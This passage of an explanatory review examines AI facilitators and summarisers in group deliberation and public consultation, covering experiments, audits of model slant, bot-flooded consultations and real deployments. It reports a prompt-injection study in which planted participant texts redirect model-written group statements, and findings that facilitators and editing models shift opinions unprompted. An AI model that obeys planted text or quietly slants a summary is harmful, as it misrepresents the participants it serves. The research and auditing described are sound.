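The finding is less secure if the test treated each person's allocation as separate evidence. Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations, but the allocations of three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent. In the extreme case where all three members always give the same answer, their three allocations carry no more information than one. A result with an apparent p of 0.001 would then have a p of about 0.06. The exact p-value may be far below 0.001, in which case the finding would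 hold up.

The women's fund received a smaller share with both facilitators, but these two results don't independently confirm each other, because the researchers compared both with the same unfacilitated chats. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share even if neither had any effect. In the first study, Gemini appeared to raise the share of an animal welfare charity, but that comparison is even weaker because the study had no unfacilitated groups of its own.

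The design may also have made groups unusually easy to steer. They had five minutes, and their allocation counted for more if they agreed, whatever they agreed on, so accepting the first precise number proposed was a sensible strategy. The study also had no human facilitator, and one who kept suggesting a fifty-fifty split might have the same effect. One exploratory result doesn't establish that groups were steered, but the effect is plausible and large enough to be worth testing again with the women's fund as the planned outcome.

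### Feeling included without speaking more

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001). Those who preferred one of the two versions mentioned inclusion 196 times in their written reasons. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

The chats do not show the greater inclusion that participants described. Members sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator than without one, and the messages were no more evenly spread. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion". Straight after each round, participants also reported feeling no more heard with a facilitator than without. They mentioned inclusion only later, when explaining their preference. Some may have been looking for a respectable reason for liking the tool.

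"Illusion" may still be too strong a word, because message counts are a crude measure of inclusion. A quiet member might send three messages in either condition but still benefit if the facilitator makes the others respond to one of them. Researchers could detect this only by measuring whose proposals the group took up.

Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which facilitator helped. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as many words as the three humans combined, and Gemini more than four times as many. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote less than half as much as either. Participants liked it least and gave it 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion productive, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5 mini and 4.1 for Gemini. Yet agreement rose by 27.9 points in its groups, compared with 26.2 in Gemini's and 17.3 in GPT-5 mini's. These differences in agreement were not significant, so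 a developer who chose a facilitator by user ratings would have picked a more talkative one with no measurable gain in agreement.

### Helping a junior member disagree

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI can help someone who has less power than the rest of the group, whereas the charity groups consisted of equals. They put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and asked them to decide whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The briefings led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

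Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell whether an objection had come from the junior.

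| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel worse, and interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a later paper on the same experiment, concludes that juniors felt ignored even when the system had passed on their views. Juniors who speak openly know that the others heard the view from a colleague, even if the group decides against them. Juniors using the channel also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

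The counterarguments worked better, perhaps because the junior was no longer the only one objecting. But about 80% of the groups' final decisions matched what the seniors wanted, and Lee and colleagues describe the outcomes as largely unchanged. As in the charity experiment, people liked the process more, but their say in the result did not visibly change. Nearly the opposite happened with the private channel. Juniors who used it wrote at least as much as before but felt less included.

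Only twelve juniors tried each design, and all were playing a role, so the exact ratings matter less than how the private channel failed. Hiding who was speaking also gave the others less reason to listen. If the wheelchair user asked an AI to bring up disabled parking for her, the council might dismiss the point more easily than if she had made it herself.

### What happens when AI agents join as members?

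AI agents can also take part as ordinary members rather than as a single facilitator, and then their number matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same abstract shape. Each member described it in a sentence and earned more the closer the sentence was to their partner's. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

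| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The groups with three and eighteen agents both converged well, but on different kinds of description. The shared vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, but was mostly geometric terms such as "triangle" and "square" in the group with eighteen. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing the shape than the agents moved towards theirs. When agents dominated the group, people also agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped produce it.

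The agents had this influence without arguing for anything. They were copies of one model, so they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Eighteen copies of a model are closer to one opinion than to eighteen independent ones, so a group that counted them separately would overestimate how widely its members shared a view.

The percentages themselves are a weak basis for policy. Judging by the number of participants, Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group for each proportion, so the dip at eight agents may be peculiar to that group. When they repeated the eight-agent condition with a smaller model, similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534, a difference almost as large as any between the proportions in the table. The participants also had no stake in the answer itself. They could call a shape a triangle to earn a few yuan, whereas a shopkeeper has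 more reason to hold out against closing the street.

An AI's influence on language can also continue after people stop using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, set to either an empathetic or a formal style. Participants then discussed the work face to face with another person, and some of the AI's language carried over into that conversation. An AI facilitator that describes the shopping street as "a trade-off between access and safety" may therefore influence how people discuss it in later meetings held without the AI.

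### A hiring decision with a right answer

These groups' decisions had no correct answer, so they could not be scored. Córdova and colleagues used a hidden profile task, in which the best option becomes clear only if members share what each of them alone knows. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a university post, who were rated on ten attributes. Everyone saw four of the ratings for each candidate, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. Before the discussion, the information each member had favored a different candidate.

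The researchers randomly assigned 138 groups to have no facilitator, a private assistant for each member, or one shared facilitator. Whenever new messages appeared, GPT-5 scored the usefulness of a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message from 0 to 100. It wrote the highest-scoring message if the score was above 70. The researchers did not give it the candidates' ratings or tell it which candidate was best.

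Without AI help, all three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups, compared with 56.5% of groups with either a shared AI facilitator or private AI assistants (p = 0.022 for each). Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed more private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private assistants chose the best candidate just as often, although they revealed an average of 1.9 items, which was not significantly more than without AI.

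The facilitator had an advantage it would lack in most real meetings, where nobody can tell it in advance who knows what. Its instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A private assistant had this information only for its own user.

### Did more groups agree on the wrong candidate?

A facilitator that pushes people to agree could raise the number of correct unanimous choices and of wrong ones at the same time. Córdova and colleagues do not report the wrong ones, but they do give odds ratios for reaching any unanimous vote, 4.11 with private assistants and 4.75 with the shared facilitator. These match 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private assistants and 38 with the shared facilitator, out of 46 each. Subtracting the correct groups gives the rest:

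| Result | No facilitator | Private assistants | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The share of groups that unanimously chose the wrong candidate rose from 17% to 25% when the two AI conditions are combined, but that increase could easily be chance. The fall in split groups is much clearer, and 22 of the 29 additional unanimous groups chose the right candidate. If the AI had only pushed groups to agree on any of the three candidates, about a third of those 29 would have been right.

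However, groups that reached unanimity were only slightly more likely to be right with an AI facilitator (69%) than without one (65%). A university that saw only a unanimous recommendation would have little reason to trust it more because an AI had facilitated the discussion.

The main measure also counts a group as wrong if two members chose the best candidate and the third did not. Under majority rule, some of the 23 split groups without a facilitator would have made the right choice, so the benefit could be smaller than 24 percentage points. Members earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate, which gave them a reason to agree.

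Better-informed members may not account for the whole gain from AI help. In 19 groups, no member had enough information after the discussion to see that the best candidate was ahead. Six of the 11 groups with AI help chose that candidate anyway, compared with one of the eight without it, though these numbers are very small.

### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. They had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message at the start encouraging members to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o in that role.

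| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best city. GPT-4o named a specific member in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, which may be why more people contributed. As in the Habermas Machine study, the human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals.

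The groups often had the facts they needed but did not use them. If each group with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad points that its members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city, but only 23% did. Alsobay and colleagues had distributed the facts so that all five members initially favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, members began with different favourites and had to work out why they disagreed.

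This may be the main reason for the different results, but there are others. GPT-4o intervened every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed help, while GPT-5 intervened at suitable moments and argued against hasty agreement. GPT-5 also had the list of who knew what. Because the two experiments differed in several ways, they can't show which feature made the hiring facilitator work. They show that getting everyone to speak is not enough when everyone starts out favouring the same wrong option.

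### Right answers and values

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can judge whether a facilitator's influence helped or hurt. In the hiring task, the influence is useful if more groups choose the best candidate, and a group fails if its three members agree on a worse one. The charity task has no correct answer, and its agreement score gives 100 points both to a group that splits the money equally and to one that gives the orphans nothing. The same score would have given full marks to the 23 AI-assisted hiring groups that agreed on the wrong candidate.

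When a group decides a question of values, such as which charity to fund, there is no correct answer to compare its decision with. Researchers can still test the software's influence by varying something no member would accept as a reason, such as which proposal the software repeats or which model runs it. If that changes where the money goes, the influence is a fault, regardless of what anyone thinks of the charity.

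Good results on hiring puzzles may not carry over to disputes about values. Bringing split groups to unanimity helped in the puzzles because the evidence, once shared, favoured one candidate. In such disputes, the same push might only persuade the outnumbered member to give in. The shopping street involves both kinds of question. The shopkeepers could work out how many lorries arrive before ten by sharing what they know, but there is no correct answer to whether a quieter Saturday is worth a longer journey to the pharmacy for the wheelchair user. A facilitator that helps with the first question could still mislead the residents on the second.

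## Who could steer the result on purpose, and how would it be noticed?

The charity facilitator moved money away from the women's fund without anyone asking it to. A developer could cause such a shift on purpose by changing the model, a convener by changing the question and the instructions, and participants by changing what the model reads. Because a deliberate slant and an accidental one can produce the same text, auditors can find a slant more easily than they can prove intent.

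### The developer's model

A developer could slant a mediator by training it on group statements that favour one side. The council would not see this in the instructions, because training changes the model's weights. Models also have political leanings that may be unintended, and the leanings measured vary from test to test.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, measured the political leanings of language models in two ways. First, 66 models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss election candidates fill in so that voters can compare their own views with the candidates'. All 66 scored to the left of the average member of parliament. Second, leading models read the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and voted on each proposal. The eight models that completed both tests agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage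 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

The models may well answer more cautiously when a principle becomes a law with drawbacks. But some of the results may also have been in their training data, since GPT-5.4's votes matched the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. Swiss centrist parties are usually on the winning side, so a model that reproduced the results would look centrist.

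Some of the differences had little to do with left-right politics. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A model like that might favour leaving the shopping street open to cars because it is open now. Mistral's answers were also consistent across the four national languages on only half of the votes, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

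A mediator rewrites other people's opinions, so a test of how a model rewrites is more relevant than a test of how it votes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* had nine models, most of them small, draft or improve social media posts with an instruction to keep the original meaning. When improving posts, one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, shifted them significantly on every topic, towards opposition on atheism and towards support on all the others. The shifts only partly matched the opinions that models gave when asked directly (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models gave favourable answers but tended to edit posts towards opposition. A council that chose its model by a political questionnaire could therefore miss a slant in the model's drafts.

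Small shifts can grow if people keep communicating through the tool. In the study's simplest model, everyone gives a weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what they hear from others. The tool moves every message a fraction 1 − m of the way towards its own position. In the long run, the average opinion moves further than the tool would have moved the original opinions in one pass, by this factor:

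(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the factor is about 1.9. In simulations on real social networks, it reached 8.9. The factor matters more when a town debates through the tool for months than when it uses the tool for a single evening.

### The convener's instructions and choice of draft

The council can steer the result without changing the model. It can ask "How should we close the street?" when some residents don't want it closed, and on Polis it also writes the first statements that people vote on. The model's instructions give the council more control, and their effect can be hard to predict from reading them.

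The best example comes from an audit of "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to add background to posts. X publishes the feature's instructions, so *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* could run them on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the post's side 35% of the time when the post was pro-choice, and more than half the time when it was pro-life. The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in turn. Without the one that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a council could slant its own tool with an equally general sentence and perhaps not realise it.

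An openly political instruction can also steer the models. Telling the post-editing models to take an ideological viewpoint changed the shifts in the expected direction, and a sufficiently conservative viewpoint reversed the shift on abortion.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning may change a model's answer, though part of the apparent effect is chance. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once. In a closer comparison, two different wordings produced different answers 7.0% of the time, while asking the identical question twice did so 4.2% of the time. The gap is small and, with only eight models, could also be due to chance.

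For some tasks the effect is larger. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models pick 20 genes from a table of results. With some models, two similarly worded instructions gave lists that barely overlapped, although each instruction gave nearly the same list every time. The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, and picking genes is a different task from summarizing opinions. Still, a council that runs its instruction ten times and gets ten similar summaries has learned only that this instruction gives stable results. Another reasonable instruction might give summaries quite different from those ten.

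Instructions can also make a summary fairer, but asking for fairness may not be enough, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they told models to give all speakers equal attention. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, had more success with prompts that present the task in terms of frequencies, such as how many people in a group hold a view. These prompts made summaries of opinions fairer, particularly with larger models, possibly because they change how the model goes about the task.

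The choice of model can matter less than these examples suggest. The 18 models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* got fairly similar average scores, though each may have left out different people.

Finally, the convener can keep generating drafts until it gets one it likes. If one draft in ten favours full closure, seven attempts give a better than even chance of producing one, and 44 give a 99% chance. The council could then publish that draft and truthfully say that an unbiased model wrote it from the residents' letters. The council could also exaggerate support for the draft. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous when it was not, or use it to justify actions that would otherwise be unwarranted.

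### Participants who exaggerate or vote tactically

Residents can try to steer the result too. Exaggeration has less effect on rankings than on scores, which is partly why Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings, but people can still lie about a ranking.

In the first section's example, 17 of the forty residents preferred full closure, 15 no closure and 8 Saturdays only. A run-off between the top two leads to no closure, the worst result for the 17. If five of them pretend that Saturdays only is their first choice, the first-choice totals become 12 for full closure, 15 for no closure and 13 for Saturdays only. The Saturday plan, which is their real second choice, then reaches the run-off and wins by 25 to 15.

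The Schulze method picks "Saturdays only" from the honest rankings, so the same people would gain nothing by lying under it. But no reasonable rule is safe in every case. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if at least three options can win and the rule leaves nothing to chance, either one voter decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking.

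A tactical voter has to guess how the others will vote, which is hard in a group whose members never meet. With the Habermas Machine, a participant can influence the process before the vote by overstating their written opinion, because the reward model uses it to predict rankings. A harsh critique might also work, since the minority's weight in the statements rose after the critique round. Tessler and colleagues' experiments don't show how often people try either tactic. Their participants had little to gain from it, but shopkeepers whose income depends on the result would have a stronger incentive.

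### Fake participants

Flooding with fake responses is mainly a problem for open consultations, because a council that invites forty named residents knows who they are. In 2023 the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, programs that post automatically. Almost all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four out of five valid respondents supported such restrictions, but counting every response would have reduced that share to about a fifth at most.

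The department noticed and left the flagged responses out of its analysis, as Bowthorpe reported in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026). The responses were easy to recognise. All but two answered exactly three questions, and none contained free text, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Ticking boxes doesn't require a language model, although news reports called the senders "AI bots". A model could have written a different letter for each fake person, which would have made the responses much harder to spot.

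A dispute in California shows how hard it is to establish what happened even when the responses contain text. In 2025 an air quality agency in the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, and its board then rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. Agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the only five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. This evidence doesn't fully support the headline of GovTech's article, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. The consultant behind the campaign says it made it easy for real residents to contact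 the board.

The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials have asked for an investigation. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the plan, so it has a stake in what an investigation would find.

People can also mistake a flood of genuine responses for a fake one. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, disputes the claim that corporate "sock puppets" were behind 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on vape taxes. It argues that a professional bot operation would have produced far more, noting that an EU consultation on daylight saving time drew 4.6 million. The responses may have come from people who care about vaping. Deleting similar letters would also exclude real people who used a campaign's template. DSIT, Britain's technology department, avoided this in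 a 2026 consultation on children's lives online by including 33,141 campaign responses in its total of 116,211 but listing them separately.

Tools that protect minorities are particularly vulnerable to fake participants. In the earlier Polis example, thirty neighbours and ten shopkeepers voted on two statements about delivery vans. "Vans must be gone by ten" scored 0.44 and "Vans must be gone by eight" scored 0.16. If ten fake accounts support eight o'clock and reject ten o'clock, and the software puts them in a group of their own, the score for ten o'clock falls to 0.04 and the score for eight o'clock only to 0.14. Eight o'clock then wins even though most of the shopkeepers reject it. A rule that gives every large enough group a veto, or its own statement, has the same weakness. These protections depend on each account belonging to a different real person.

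### Text aimed at the model

A participant can also submit text that addresses the model and tries to change what it writes, which security researchers call prompt injection. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this on seven small models, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. In each test, a planted text replaced one participant's opinion. A program then classified the resulting group statement as for, against or unclear, and compared it with the statement the model had written from the original opinions.

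The models were most vulnerable to planted texts when a group had no clear majority. Texts in favour of a policy turned 79% of unclear statements and 58% of opposing ones into supportive statements. Texts against a policy turned 49% of unclear statements and 35% of supportive ones into opposing statements. With nearly all the models, texts that helped right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than texts that helped left-wing pro-independence parties.

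These figures probably overstate the danger. If a group is split three to two and the planted text replaces one of the majority's opinions, the remaining opinions are split two to two. Even a model that ignores the planted text should then change its statement.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defences | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
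| A reasoning model that removes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| The same, with opinions condensed into a position and reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, with training to count the positions before writing | 20.2% |

The first defence removed 99.3% of the planted texts and no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. Too few planted texts remained to explain most of those changes. More likely, the small model was bad at working out what the majority thought. Training it to reason through everyone's position step by step fixed much of this, so reasoning seems to have helped the model count opinions more accurately as well as resist manipulation.

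The full set of defences also changed the statement's position in about 15% of cases with no planted text, compared with the undefended model's statement. The planted texts were fairly simple, and Gudiño-Rosero points out that attackers can study any published detector and learn to get past it. The seven models are also much weaker than today's best, which might resist better. A council with forty letters could defend itself more easily by having someone read them.

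### An audit of the shopping street

The council could check its tool with the same forty letters. Suppose each resident has also stated how many hours a week the street should close, and the median is 20. An auditor gives the letters to three models, in five random orders, with the council's instructions and with a plain instruction to find common ground. Ten runs of each combination produce 300 drafts. The auditor notes how many hours of closure each draft proposes and calculates the share above 20. The results might look like this, with 50 drafts behind each figure:

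| | Council's instructions | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 52% |
| Model B | 74% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 72% |

If a model were equally likely to favour either side, its share would usually fall between 36% and 64% by chance. The council's instructions push all three models towards longer closure, and Model C favours it even without them. If the council had tested only Model C, it might have attributed all of the bias to the model.

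An uneven split is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove unfairness. If the residents who want more than 20 hours want 60, while the others want 15, a fair compromise could easily be above the median. An even split can also hide a problem, because a draft that proposes exactly 20 hours but drops the disabled parking would pass this test.

Each check finds some kinds of steering and misses others:

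| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run | A published draft that is unusual for the tool | A slant that affects every run |
| Change the model | A slant in one developer's model | A slant that the models share |
| Change the order of the letters | An advantage for early or late letters | Anything that doesn't depend on order |
| Change or remove instructions | A slanted instruction | A slanted question or model |
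| Compare drafts with the median opinion | A slant that all the models share | Omissions, and fake residents who move the median |
| Remove one letter at a time | A planted text, or one letter with too much influence | Several planted texts that work together |
| Add groups without the tool | Opinion changes that the tool causes | Anything that affects both sets of groups, such as the question |

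Since some models favour early speakers, a convener could steer the result by putting its allies' letters first. Changing the order of the letters and running the model again can expose this, as well as accidental effects of the order.

Comparing three models can miss a slant that all three share. Barmettler found that leading models agreed with each other on the questionnaire more than politicians of the same party did, and in the post-editing study, models from different developers showed largely similar shifts. The auditor could test for a shared slant with made-up letters, twenty for closure and twenty against, with equally strong arguments on both sides. If the models are slanted, their drafts should lean to one side.

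The best evidence of the tool's effect on people comes from comparing groups that use it with groups that don't. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in the charity experiment by comparing groups with and without a facilitator. But forty residents are far too few for this comparison. With twenty in each condition, support for closure would have to differ by about 31 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the council would need about 390 people in each condition, and more if members of a group influence one another. A national government or a developer could run that test once and publish the results for every town to use.

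Researchers have tried most of these checks separately, on posts, parliamentary debates and charity donations. The comparison with the median has a mixed record, because Tessler and colleagues' 2024 version could not detect a slant that was the same in every group. In their 2026 paper, they also propose, but did not test, tools that look inside the model and continuously check whether it follows principles of fairness.

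### Published records and outside checks

An outsider can repeat the audit only if the council publishes the question, the full instructions, the exact version of the model, the order of the letters, the voting rule and every draft, including the ones it rejected. The council should also settle the instructions before it reads the letters. Otherwise it could try twenty versions and publish only the one that gave the result it wanted. An outsider could detect this only from a complete log.

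In the audit of X, the researchers could have measured Grok's bias without the published instructions, but they would have struggled to trace it to one guideline. However, they ran the instructions themselves, so their results apply to the live feature only if X uses the same ones. Publishing instructions also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. The researchers argue that EU law leaves a gap, because it is unclear whether the AI Act requires developers to test whether their models push texts in one direction.

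Outsiders can sometimes find problems with very little access. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe a flaw in the US government's website for comments on proposed rules. Anyone could claim that a single comment represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the public total. When they tried it, one total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had actually received about 164,000. The agency that runs the website removed the question that allowed this in September 2026, a date Marcum and Haddad worked out from archived copies of the site's code.

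Re-analysis is harder when the responses are not public. The researchers who studied the vaping consultation relied on government reports and a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny reports that they could not verify the department's classification or find out who had sent the responses. Publishing all the letters about the shopping street would compromise residents' privacy, since a letter about needing to park near the pharmacy could easily identify its writer. The council could instead give the full letters to an independent auditor and let each resident check that their own letter is in the file.

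## Do the tools advise or decide in practice?

A slanted draft can do a lot of harm if the street closes for whatever hours the winning draft proposes, but it does little if a council officer reads it and then talks to the residents.

The broadest source on actual use is the 2026 study by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung. It sorts its 50 cases into nine types by what the software does, not by who has the final say. The most common types are translation, chatbots that answer residents' questions, and "sense-making", which includes clustering and summarising. The study recommends that AI support practitioners and participants without replacing them, and a policy brief by Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) likewise says that AI must not replace democratic judgment.

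Many of these tools may have little authority simply because they are new. Another chapter of the study, the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, counts 32 of the 50 cases as pilots or one-off projects, and most were local. The researchers found the cases through desk research and warn that the results don't represent all uses of AI in participation.

### Four degrees of authority

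For the shopping street, a model's text could have any of these roles:

| What happens to the text | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It informs staff | An officer uses a summary of the letters to write a report | The officer |
| Participants approve it | The forty residents vote on a draft statement | The residents |
| Officials must respond | The council has to accept the statement or publish its reasons for refusing | The councillors |
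| It takes effect by itself | The street closes for the hours in the winning draft | Nobody, short of changing the software |

A text is decisive only if it takes effect by itself. Even if residents approve a statement unanimously, the council can ignore it unless the council has promised to respond. One process can combine several of these roles.

Real cases range across the whole scale, though most are near the top of the table:

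| Case | Software | Role of the output | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's Consult | Language model | Informs staff | Ministers |
| Engaged California | Language model | Informs staff | State and local officials |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Vote clustering | Informs staff | Anthropic |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky | Vote clustering, then a language model | Informs volunteers and planners | County and city bodies |
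| Deschutes County, Oregon | AI transcription and analysis | Participants approve recommendations | The assembly, then local bodies |
| Taiwan's Uber consultation | Vote clustering | Officials respond in public | Ministries |
| Community Notes on X | Statistical scoring of ratings | Takes effect by itself | The score |

### Reports that inform staff

With Consult, officials write the analysis from the themes the model assigned, and ministers decide. In the tool's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, the analysts wanted more control over some steps, according to the OECD. The Scottish government later introduced a bill to regulate such procedures, but this does not show whether a manual analysis would have led to a different bill.

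Engaged California is a state programme that collects residents' views online. In autumn 2025 it asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes a plan to have a language model extract the problems and solutions in each comment, count the solutions and announce the most popular. The plan failed because the comments were too long and varied for the solutions to match. Staff instead drew up categories from a random sample of comments and had the model apply them to the rest. The result was a searchable collection with 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

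This change also reduced the model's authority. With a ranking, officials would have seen which ideas had won, even though the count depended on whether the model treated two similar suggestions as one. With a sorted collection, readers have to choose for themselves. They also depend less on any one label, which helped because the model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it couldn't place. Staff improved the instructions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. The office says the ideas are already informing programmes such as the Governor's Innovation Fellows, but doesn't say which ideas led to which changes.

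The programme's earlier pilot asked survivors of the Los Angeles fires about rebuilding and produced 19 recommendations. The office said in *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* that the survivors' priorities would "inform and guide" officials. Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California branch is a partner in the programme, argues that changing political culture depends on "repeated, credible instances of public voice influencing policy". The programme has yet to meet this fair standard in public.

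A third round, open to all Californians, dealt with AI itself. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item from the governor's office, lists the three most popular themes: making AI companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting rules for its safe use. It says the recommendations will "help guide" policy and add to the governor's existing framework, which includes SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. SB 53 took effect before this round began, so the consultation can't have caused it, but listing existing policies can easily make a consultation look influential.

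Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar exercise in 2023 on the principles an AI system should follow. Gelauff recounts that about a thousand US adults wrote and voted on statements in Polis. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, rewrote widely supported statements as principles and trained an experimental model on them. Participants had no vote on the edited text or on whether the company would use it. Anthropic later chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution it used for Claude 3, so the public influenced a real product at the company's discretion.

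### Bowling Green's long route to a plan

Bowling Green combined vote clustering with a language model. In 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the town and the surrounding Warren County submitted about 4,000 ideas on Polis and cast more than a million votes. Google's Sensemaker turned the results into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. The tool runs on Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*.

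The report then went to eight groups of local volunteers, who combined it with their own ideas. InnoEngine, a consultancy working for the county, merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities with guidance from a steering committee. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented the priorities to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

The volunteers and consultants did more than copy the residents' favourite ideas. One of the nine priorities is developing the riverfront, and the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* quotes the head of the county government as saying that this idea had over 80% positive feedback. But the first priority is a joint effort to tell the region's story, which was the subject of one of the volunteer groups. More sidewalks had overwhelming support in the vote. The short descriptions of the priorities don't mention them, though they could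 come under a promise to design for residents' health.

Nothing in the plan is binding yet. According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), staff have re-sorted the votes under the headings of a land-use plan and are drafting goals with the volunteer groups. They planned more meetings and surveys from August to the end of 2026, and the finished plan is due at the end of 2027. In each round, people can correct the model's mistakes, but someone could also drop what the residents wanted.

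### Approval by participants and replies from ministries

In Deschutes County, a citizens' assembly of 30 residents discussed youth homelessness over two weekends in late 2024. The OECD reports that AI software transcribed and analysed the discussions for the facilitators, and that the residents approved 23 recommendations, each with more than 77% support. The residents could vote down any recommendation that the software had garbled, but their vote gave them no power over the county's budget.

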